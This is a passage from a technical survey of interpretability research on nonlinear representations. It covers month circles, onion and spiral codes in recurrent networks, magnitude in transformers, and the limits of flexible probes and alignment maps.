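Prieto and colleagues found that interference between features in superposition, usually treated as noise, can improve reconstruction when the features are correlated. If "Christmas" is the only word in a chunk, the network reconstructs it as about 0.2 instead of 1. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so when both words are present, the output for "Christmas" rises towards 1. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test chunks that contained "Christmas". If a chunk mentions every month,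 the months' effects on "Christmas" almost cancel out because their directions are spread around the circle.

This arrangement depends on the network having fewer dimensions than features. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a loop, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and in perpendicular directions when it had twelve. The month circle in the Wikipedia network also disappeared as m increased.

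Karkada and colleagues' word vectors behave differently. Their basic derivation gives a circle even though it assumes enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. The two models differ because word2vec has to match the associations between words however many dimensions it has, while Prieto's network only has to reconstruct its input. A language model does neither exactly, so it isn't clear whether its circles should fade as it gets wider.

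### Features that code presence and features that code a value

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature that can produce a circle. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something, such as the word "March", is present, and a linear classifier can detect it. The directions for different months need no particular arrangement, so a circle appears only if correlations in the data and limited space produce one. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear probe can predict, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting two of these numbers against each other can give a map or a circle even without correlations in the data.

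To show the second kind, they trained small networks on two tasks: adding numbers that wrap around after 112, and saying in which direction one US city lies from another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two cities or numbers occurred together more often than others. A linear probe could still predict the coordinates of cities it hadn't trained on, with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then removed parts of the representation:

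| Task | Full accuracy | Only value-coding directions kept | Value-coding directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition with wrapping | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

These networks use their maps and circles, but the month circle in the compression experiment reflects which words occur together, and that network doesn't calculate with angles.

This is why Prieto and colleagues argue that a circle need not contradict the linear representation hypothesis, even the version in which every feature is a single direction. They think value-coding features are more of a problem for the version based on mathematical linearity, in which scaling a feature up should only make it more intense. Doubling a cosine of 0.5 gives 1, which is the cosine of a different angle, and doubling again gives 2, which isn't the cosine of any angle. The problem mostly goes away if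 the feature is the whole point on the plane, as Olah suggested, because scaling the cosine and sine together leaves the angle unchanged.

The two definitions also overlap, because when the months lie on a circle, linear probes can decode both the month and the cosine and sine of its angle. Successful decoding therefore can't show which kind of feature the network has.

### Choosing between explanations of the same circle

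A circle of months could come from the statistics of text, from the compression of one-dimensional features, or from a value that the model uses in calculations. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose a fourth explanation, in which a feature has a continuous value and the similarity between activations reflects distance along a curve. All four fit the plots that Engels and colleagues published, so finding another circle of months would not help distinguish between them.

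Some of the curves could also come from the plotting method. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss evidence that principal component analysis finds waves in almost any data that change smoothly over time or space. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that even a random walk gives Lissajous curves. The curves for years are therefore weak evidence on their own. The amplitudes that Karkada and colleagues predicted from word counts are more informative, because smoothness alone doesn't determine them.

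Text that mentions two months could help show whether a model represents the presence of each month or a single value on the circle. On a flat circle, the directions for March and May add up to 1.73 times the direction for April. A model that represents the months as separate features and has to keep track of both would need dimensions outside the plane to avoid confusing them with April. In Prieto's network, a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so their directions can't all have been in one plane. If a language model can also report both months, but answers "April" when everything outside the plane is removed, that would favour separate features over a single position on the circle.

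Researchers can test where the geometry comes from by retraining a model on altered text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for numbers, whose vectors in language models contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random in proportion to how often each number appeared. The waves remained, because how often a number appears in text varies with the same periods, but linear probes for a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 fell to chance accuracy. The waves and the linearly readable remainders therefore had different causes, which researchers could not have learned from a plot of the waves.

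Fu and colleagues also found that the training text alone doesn't determine the geometry. They compared a transformer, the usual design for language models, with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, trained on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer. It scored no better than chance on the LSTM, even though the LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger. The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups for different digits overlapped. This counts against Karkada and colleagues' suggestion that the geometry is largely independent of a model's architecture.

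The same experiment with months would replace each month name in ordinary text with a random one but leave calendar questions intact. If the circle came from seasonal associations, it should disappear. If the model still learned a circle, the calendar questions would be a likely cause, and moving points around the circle would show whether the model used it to answer those questions.

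## Storing a sequence by magnitude in recurrent networks

The circles for days and months are evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but a linear probe with two outputs can still read them. Small recurrent networks provide a stronger counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks seemed to store a token along the same direction wherever it occurred in the list, and to record its position by the size of the vector. Csordás and colleagues called this an onion representation because the network has to peel away the first token before it can read the next.

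### The repeat task

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates after every token. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose state h changes at step t according to

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and u_t is new content that the network computes from the current token and its previous state. Each number in the gate z_t sets how much the new content replaces the old, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1.

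Each input was a random list of one to nine tokens from a set of 30, followed by a signal to start repeating the list. The network could not look back at the list, so its state at that point had to contain every token and its position. As it repeated the list, the network received each token it output as its next input. After training on a million lists, networks with 48 numbers in their state repeated 95% of new lists perfectly, those with 64 repeated 97% perfectly, and larger ones made almost no mistakes.

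### One subspace for each position or pair

The researchers first hypothesized that the state has a separate linear subspace for each position in the list. They tested this with a version of distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues later used to find where Llama adds. The method learns a rotation of the state and assigns each rotated coordinate to at most one position. If the hypothesis is right, copying the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 from the state for "bhai" into the state for "fdgc" should make the network output "bdac". This worked well for networks with 512 or more numbers in their state and almost never for those with 128 or fewer.

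They next proposed that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would help a network that receives its own output, because after outputting "d" it could look for the stored pair that begins with "d" and output the other half. This can't be the whole method, since a token that occurs twice can begin two different pairs. The pair hypothesis is also easier to satisfy, because its test copies more of the other state, so any network that passes the single-position test should pass this one too. The pair hypothesis explained the networks of size 256 and about half of the cases at size 128, but it failed for the two smallest sizes.

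The researchers looked at the gates to find out what the small networks did instead. In a network of size 1,024, different gates shut sharply at different points in the list, which froze some coordinates after each token and gave each position its own space. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token went into the same coordinates as the earlier ones, but in a smaller amount. For example, if a gate is 1 at the first token and 1/11 at the second, the state then contains ten parts of the first token's content to one part of the second's.

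### Two tokens on one line

A list of two tokens shows how this affects a linear probe. Suppose each token has vector a or b, and the network stores the first position at a scale of 1 and the second at 0.1. The four possible states then lie on one straight line, parallel to the line joining a and b. The table shows where each state falls on it, counting a as +1 and b as −1.

| List | State | Place on the line | Second token |
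|---|---|---|---|
| bb | b + 0.1b | −1.1 | b |
| ba | b + 0.1a | −0.9 | a |
| ab | a + 0.1b | +0.9 | b |
| aa | a + 0.1a | +1.1 | a |

A linear probe can identify the first token by checking which side of zero the state is on. The second token, however, alternates b, a, b, a along the line. A linear classifier can only cut the line once, so it gets at most three of the four states right. A least-squares fit does worse. It explains about 1% of the variance in the second token, and the sign of its output is right half the time. Subtracting the first token leaves only 0.1a or 0.1b, which a linear probe can tell apart perfectly.

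The network can do this subtraction because its output is fed back as its next input. When the state is a + 0.1b, the output layer picks the largest component and outputs "a". The network then receives "a" as input, subtracts the vector a from its state and reads "b" from what remains.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy network that works this way, with each token stored at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. They chose a ratio below one half so that the later tokens combined can never outweigh the current one. They trained only the token vectors and the output layer, and all five copies learned to repeat lists perfectly. This shows that an onion code can solve the task, but it doesn't show that the GRUs use one.

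The onion code is linear in that the state is a sum of token vectors. But it violates Olah's scaling condition, because multiplying 0.1a by ten changes "a in second place" to "a in first place".

### Replacing a token

To test the hypothesis on the GRUs, the researchers tried to replace the token at position j by adding one vector to the finished state:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b.$$

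Here E_new and E_old are vectors for the new and old tokens, learned for this test. The scale s_j depends only on the position. Its parameters g, γ, β and b each have one number per coordinate of the state, and the term with γ lets the scale shrink exponentially. In the two-token example, changing "ab" to "aa" means adding 0.1(a − b), and changing it to "bb" means adding b − a. The intervention succeeds if the network then repeats the whole list with the new token in the right place.

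| State size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The single-position test is harder than the others because it replaces about half of the tokens at once. The pair and onion tests each replace one token, so comparing them is fairer. At size 64, the results are 1% for the pair test and 87% for the onion test.

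When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1 as a control, the onion intervention's accuracy fell to 21%. The scale could still change by equal steps from one position to the next, so the result suggests that the exponential shrinking matters. It also shows that the learned token vectors could not have produced the 87% accuracy without the right scales.

The onion formula's success in the small networks shows that the vectors for a token at different positions are closely related. The formula uses 2,176 numbers to describe the vectors for all 270 combinations of token and position, while 270 unrelated vectors in a 64-dimensional state would take 17,280. Superposition, in which a network gives each combination its own direction, might also make a linear probe fail because of interference, but it alone doesn't predict that the vectors are related.

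The formula is more general than the researchers' description of the code, however. Because each coordinate has its own scale, some can shrink faster than others, and a token's direction can change from one position to the next. Size alone would encode the position only if every coordinate shrank at the same rate.

### An ordinary nonlinear probe also failed

Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to read the list from the finished state. For comparison, they trained a second set of GRUs that received blank inputs while repeating the list and so could not use feedback to remove tokens from the state. The table gives the probes' accuracy at size 64.

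| Probe | GRUs with feedback | GRUs without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Ordinary nonlinear | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU decoder without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU decoder with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion | 97% | 96% |

The onion hypothesis predicts that a decoder should succeed if it identifies the largest token, subtracts it at the right scale and repeats. The onion probe does this and reached 97%, whereas the linear probe reached 1% and an ordinary nonlinear probe reached only 4%. Someone who explained the linear probe's result by saying only that the tokens "must be encoded nonlinearly" would naturally have expected the ordinary nonlinear probe to succeed.

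The two-token example suggests why the ordinary probe did so badly. With two possible tokens and nine positions, an ideal onion code puts 512 states on the line, and the last token changes from each state to the next. A probe has to place 511 boundaries correctly to read that token in one step. A probe with a single hidden layer of ReLU units would need about as many units as boundaries, and the real task has 30 tokens instead of two. Still, the state determines the list, so a large enough nonlinear probe could learn to read it, and Csordás and colleagues go too far when they say that a decoder without feedback can't read an onion code.

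Small network size doesn't fully explain the onion code. Csordás and colleagues point out that a small network would struggle to keep so many directions apart, but the comparison GRUs, which were the same size and had no feedback, learned the task using a code that a linear probe could mostly read. Feedback makes an onion code usable and seems to make it the easier code for small networks to learn.

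The onion probe also reached 96% on the networks without feedback, which weakens its success as evidence for storage by magnitude. Its classifier is a small nonlinear network, so it can probably read other codes too. The intervention distinguishes the hypotheses better than the probe does, at least in small networks.

### Where the onion intervention doesn't discriminate

The onion intervention also worked on large networks, where the other tests had found separate subspaces. At size 1,024, swapping subspaces was 100% accurate and the onion intervention was 94% accurate. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion intervention works there because the gates in large networks also start open and then close in order. The intervention's formula has a separate decay rate for each coordinate, so it can roughly imitate coordinates that freeze at different positions. Its success on a large network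 therefore doesn't show that the network uses an onion code.

It did much worse on some of the GRUs without feedback:

| State size, no feedback | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 6% | 37% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 18% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 24% | 41% | 76% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

At size 64, the onion intervention scored 41% on networks without feedback and 87% on networks with feedback. This gap is the best evidence that the intervention can fail when a small network uses a different code. By size 256, its scores no longer distinguish the two kinds of network.

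The networks without feedback also serve as a control for the earlier negative results on small GRUs. At size 64, the search found pair subspaces that worked 95% of the time in these networks, compared with 1% in ordinary networks. The failure on ordinary networks of that size therefore can't be explained by the method being unable to find subspaces in so few dimensions. At size 48, that explanation could still apply, because the search scored only 18% even in the control, though those networks also hadn't learned the task well.

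Another test would be to add random noise to the state. In an onion code, the last tokens have the smallest scales, so a little noise should destroy them first. In the toy network, the ninth token's scale is 0.0007 times the first token's. The GRUs may be more robust than this suggests, because they learned onion codes easily even with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits. Csordás and colleagues think many coordinates may store redundant copies.

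### From an onion to a spiral

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion code on real words. They studied an LSTM, another kind of gated recurrent network, which earlier researchers had trained to repeat 30,000 common English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). The model has one network that reads the word and another that repeats it, each with a hidden size of 128.

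They measured how much each phoneme changed the state of the reading network. The change was smaller later in the word, as the onion hypothesis predicts. Untrained networks of the same design showed no such decline, so the LSTM had learned it. But the vectors for one phoneme pointed in similar directions only at neighbouring positions and were almost perpendicular at distant ones, whereas in an onion code they would stay parallel.

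Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and also turns by a constant angle at each position. They compared the codes by changing one phoneme in the state and checking whether the LSTM produced the intended sequence.

| Code | Real word changed to a made-up one | Made-up word changed to a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
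| Subspace for each pair | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Onion | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Spiral | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The spiral formula has slightly fewer parameters than the onion one, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage. Adding the same rotation to the onion formula lowered its accuracy from 65% to 62%. The onion intervention did worst at late positions, where the shrinking scale leaves little difference between neighboring positions.

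Simpler formulas, each trained once, give a better idea of how much size contributes. The purest magnitude code, in which the direction stays fixed and only a single number changes from one position to the next, reached 63.5%, close to the onion formula's 65.0% in the same comparison. Adding a second component, so that the direction could change as well, raised this to 72.3%, and eight components gave 78.0%. Size therefore accounts for most of the performance in this LSTM, but direction adds something that the original hypothesis left out. A scale that changed by equal steps did as well as the onion formula, at 65.8%, so the exponential shrinking that seemed important in the GRUs isn't needed here.

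The size of the spiral's advantage is less certain. When the researchers started from the LSTM's own input vectors instead of averaged phoneme vectors, the spiral's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 80.7%, an increase about as large as the gap between the two codes. When the original and the target were both real words, the onion and spiral interventions both scored over 99%, so that test couldn't distinguish them. The results also come from a single trained network.

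*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Sharma and colleagues on networks that have to recall features after a delay. A linear recurrent network multiplies its stored vectors by the same matrix at every step. This usually rotates a vector as well as changing its length, so the vector naturally traces a spiral. An onion code is the special case in which only the length changes.

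Momeni and colleagues also looked for the code in recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The response changed less from one phoneme to the next later in a word, which fits both codes. The recordings can't show whether the brain uses this to keep track of position, and they include too few repetitions to test for rotation.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have brought recurrent designs back into use, but there is little evidence on whether these models use magnitude codes. As *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains, Mamba has a gate that depends on the current token. A high gate value nearly resets the state in favour of that token, and a low value preserves what is already stored. A Mamba model could therefore build an onion code by gradually lowering its gate through a list.

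*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that Mamba's hidden states grew in magnitude as a text repeated itself. This shows that their magnitude depends on the context, but not that it records a token's position. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), which studied small Mamba models trained to look up values by their keys, is more relevant. The state seemed uninterpretable at first, but projecting it onto the vocabulary revealed the stored pairs. This suggests that the models don't use an onion code, which a decoder has to peel one layer at a time. However, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, an onion code is badly suited to lookups in arbitrary order. Training Mamba on their repeat task would be a fairer test.

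### What normalisation removes in transformers

Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey gives the GRU as its only example of an onion representation, and evidence from transformers is mostly indirect. In 2023, Chi and colleagues suggested that transformers without explicit position information could use the size of an activation to tell a token's position. Early attention layers average over all the tokens so far, and the average of k perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 1/√k, so later activations should be shorter. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) reports this pattern in untrained networks. After the networks were trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, the lengths no longer reliably followed this order, and in one example the order was reversed in the last layer. The similarity between neighbouring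 activations was generally a better guide to position.

Transformers also normalise their activations, which might seem to rule out a magnitude code. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, give the usual formula, which most of the open models they studied apply before each attention block and MLP:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} \odot g, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

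The list g contains learned weights that are the same for every token. Multiplying x by ten leaves the result unchanged, so the block receives no information about the activation's magnitude.

However, normalisation preserves the proportions within an activation, and an onion code depends mainly on those. The state a + 0.1b still contains ten times as much of a as of b after we divide it by its length. If a and b are perpendicular, the four states in the two-token example lie on an arc instead of a line, but the second token still alternates along it, so a linear probe would still fail. The main loss is that "a" and "aa" become identical, because their states, a and 1.1a, differ only in length. Csordás and colleagues' onion probe still worked even though it normalised the state before identifying each token.

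In the most common design, the block takes a normalised copy of the activation as input and adds its output to the original, which keeps its length. Doubling that length halves the relative effect of the block's output, so length can influence the model even though normalisation removes it from the block's input.

Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, measured such effects in the language model Pythia-410M. They changed either the direction or the length of its middle-layer activations, moving them the same distance in both cases. For small moves, changing the direction increased the model's prediction loss by 0.368, while changing the length increased it by only 0.009. Length had the larger effect on a test of subject–verb agreement with larger moves, where accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.1% when they changed the length and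 to 87.9% when they changed the direction. Pythia uses a slightly different kind of normalisation from the formula above, and models that use that formula showed different patterns. These results show that length affects the model's behaviour, but not that length stores a particular variable.

An activation's length may still carry little of the information that probes are used to find. Normalisation divides each token's activation by a different number, so no fixed linear map can reproduce it. A linear probe could therefore, in principle, do better on one version than the other. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared probes for grammatical structure on activations before and after normalisation, and the best scores were almost the same, at 0.7755 and 0.7741 respectively.

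Attention provides clearer evidence that transformers use magnitude. A token's query vector q and an earlier token's key vector k determine how strongly the first attends to the second, through the product

$$q \cdot k = \lVert q \rVert\,\lVert k \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between them. A longer query makes attention more selective, and a longer key makes the effect of a match or mismatch stronger. Some recent models, including Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, normalise queries and keys as well, which removes nearly all of this information.

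*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the lengths of keys by swapping those lengths between tokens at the same position in different texts, leaving the keys' directions unchanged. The loss rose by 0.188 in a small model with standard attention, and by 0.00012 in a model that normalised its queries and keys. The standard model therefore relies on each token's key having the right length. But because the swaps were between tokens at the same position, the experiment does not test whether length records position.

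Transformers have less need for an onion code than recurrent networks do, because attention can read each earlier token's own activation. Csordás and colleagues think one could still arise, since large language models must fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small activation. Researchers could test this by training a transformer to compress a list into a single token's activation and then repeat the list. An attention head could write an onion code there by giving successive tokens smaller and smaller weights. If linear probes and subspace swaps failed on that activation but the onion intervention succeeded, the transformer would be using the same kind of code as the small GRUs.

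## Decoders flexible enough to fit any network

An onion code is a specific proposal about how a network stores a list, and tests could have shown it to be wrong. A researcher whose linear probe fails can also make a much broader claim, that the network encodes the information in some unspecified nonlinear way. The usual evidence for this claim is that a more flexible decoder succeeds, but this is weak evidence if the decoder would probably succeed even if the claim were false.

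### How many labels a linear probe can fit

Even a linear probe can fit random labels if there are few enough of them. In d dimensions, the probe has d weights and a constant, so it has d + 1 adjustable parameters. If d + 1 activations are in general position (in a plane, three points not on one line), the probe can fit any assignment of +1 and −1 labels to them, because w·h + b = label gives d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. With d + 2 points, some labellings are always impossible. For example, no linear probe in a plane can fit the XOR labels on the four corners of a square.

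The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so linear probes on them have a VC dimension of 4,097. Given twice that many examples in general position, a linear probe can still fit half of all possible labellings.

The VC dimension also limits how much worse a classifier can do on new examples. With at least 95% probability, its error rate on new data from the same source exceeds its error rate on n training examples by no more than

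$$\sqrt{\frac{D\left(\ln(2n/D) + 1\right) + 4.4}{n}},$$

where D is the VC dimension. For the Llama probe with 10,000 training examples, this comes to more than 1, which guarantees nothing. With a million examples it is still 0.17. Holding back some data is much cheaper, since 1,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate a probe's accuracy to within about three percentage points.

A family of classifiers that can fit any labels resembles a theory that no observation could refute. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compare the VC dimension with a similar measure that Popper proposed in 1934. Popper's dimension is the largest number of observations that can never refute a theory, whatever they are. For linear classifiers it is two in a space of any dimension, because three points on a line with the labels +1, −1, +1 rule out every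 linear classifier. Popper's dimension depends on the arrangement of points that is hardest to fit, while the VC dimension depends on the easiest.

Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper either made a mistake or was interested in a different problem. VC theory deals with data that arrive passively, whereas Popper's scientists look for counterexamples. A researcher studying a network can also look for them, because they choose the inputs. In the onion example with two tokens, the states for "bb", "ba" and "ab" lie on one line in that order, and their second tokens are b, a and b. Those three inputs refute a linear code for the second token, even in a space with thousands of dimensions.

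Popper also thought that a theory with fewer adjustable parameters was easier to refute. Corfield and colleagues give a counterexample, the classifier sign(sin βx), which has one parameter. If the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have the labels +1, −1 and +1, setting β to 101π classifies all three correctly. However far we continue this sequence of points, we can choose β to match any labels, so the classifier's VC dimension is infinite. Akaike's score would subtract only one point for this parameter. The number of weights in a nonlinear probe is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the probe can fit.

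### Control tasks

The control with randomised labels directly tests what a probe can fit. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. They called the gap between a probe's scores on the real and random tags its selectivity.

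| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probes gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and over 20 points on the random ones. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a simpler one. The nonlinear probe also scored higher on the control, with 93.0% against 82.4%, so its advantage on the real task could have come from memorising words.

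Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes for grammatical tags scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. They also found that dropout, a popular way to prevent overfitting, did not reliably make nonlinear probes more selective, but using far fewer hidden units did.

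Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached a high score by memorising, but not that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. It would have ranked worst in the study by selectivity, but it ranked best on another test in the same study. Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations contain no information about the random labels, but activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random label.

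A control also has to test for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would help the model recover an answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which position alone can't explain.

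### Measuring information or the effort to extract it

In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers who want to know how much information activations contain should not restrict the probe at all. Let T be the property and R the activations. The information that R carries about T is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. A probe's expected loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R). The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate, however complicated it is.

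But by this measure, the answer is largely known in advance. By the data processing inequality, R can't contain more information about T than the sentence S does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, R contains exactly as much:

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

An untrained network with this property contains as much information about grammar as a trained one.

The more useful question is how easily a probe can extract the information. In a second paper that year, Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing accuracy with complexity across many probes, instead of choosing one. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on it.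 She then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and they retrain the probe after each block. The total number of bits is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Each label has K possible values, and the first block contains n₁ labels. The probe trained on the first i blocks assigns probability pᵢ to the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which would take 1,000 bits to send without the activations. A probe on one layer reaches 95% accuracy after 100 examples, and a probe on another layer reaches it only after 800. If each probe does no better than guessing until then, the description length is about 358 bits for the first layer and about 857 for the second. A researcher who reported only the final accuracy would treat the two layers as equal.

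Description length penalises a probe for needing many examples rather than directly for its size. A large probe gains little from memorising random labels, because it can't predict the label of a word it hasn't seen. But a short description shows only that this kind of probe can extract the information easily, and the network may not use that information.

### Alignment maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that probing researchers never settled how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Many turned to interventions, which were supposed to avoid the problem by testing what a network uses. Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem returns if researchers allow arbitrary nonlinear descriptions of the activations.

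Interventions of this kind use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation into a new list of coordinates. The researcher assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable of a hypothesised algorithm, then tests the assignment as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and apply φ to both activations.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's.
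3. Apply the inverse of φ to the result and let the network finish its run.

The share of successful swaps is again the interchange intervention accuracy. If φ is a rotation, this procedure is distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used. But the formal definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, doesn't require φ to be linear.

### A map from any network to any algorithm

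Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable a coordinate in the order that the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
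- The network already performs the task correctly.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network performs the task. Given them, any algorithm that performs the same task provably has an alignment map that makes every swap between real inputs succeed.

The main idea of the proof is to build a lookup table. The inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and φ turns the activation for input i into the coordinates (i, i, …, i). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of every variable. Copying the first coordinate from input j gives (j, i, …, i), which no input would normally produce. The inverse of φ can therefore send this list to any activation not already in use, including one that makes the network output the algorithm's answer.

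The third assumption provides one such activation for each output. Changing that activation slightly leaves the output the same, so each output has uncountably many. The swaps need only countably many, so no two have to share an activation, and φ stays invertible. For a network with several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

In the earlier example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. The map looks up this pair of questions and supplies an activation that makes the model output "December", perhaps a slightly altered copy of the one from "one month after November". The model does not need to combine October with two. With 1,000 questions, the map has to store 999,000 such answers, one for each ordered pair, so the algorithm is in the map rather than the model.

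Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in philosophy in 1988, when he argued that almost any physical object implements every finite computation if we are free to choose which of its states correspond to which steps. The common response is to restrict which correspondences count. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to say when a system implements a computation, and connect the question to generalisation and prediction. A lookup table does badly at both because it has no entry for a new input.

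### Learning the maps in practice

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear maps. They used reversible neural networks for the nonlinear maps so that they could always compute the inverse.

They began with small networks that take four vectors and decide whether

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4),$$

meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The trained networks were over 99% accurate. With linear maps, algorithms that compute one or both equalities first fitted the early layers much better than the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared and accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. In an untrained network, the most complex map still reached over 80%, where guessing gives about 50%.

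One algorithm, which stores a copy of x₁ and calculates everything else from it, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the information was still there. Sutter and colleagues found that no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activation. A nonlinear map trained on 1,000 swaps got over 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million training swaps it got no more than 55% right even on the training data. The map was probably too small. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two equality values were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values. To recover x₁, the map would have to magnify differences that the network had almost removed.

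The failure partly reflects the network, which had nearly discarded x₁. But it also depends on the size of the map, so a researcher might eliminate the failure by using a larger map.

Another experiment is more worrying because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used. They trained small networks on a task that two algorithms solve equally well. Both algorithms start from three yes-or-no facts about the input, A, B and C. The first calculates "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The second calculates "A or C", then checks whether both that and B are true. They trained some networks to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in their second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's.

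| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | the same | about 100% | about 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | about 75% | almost 100% |
| B and (A or C) | the same | about 100% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | about 65% | 100% |

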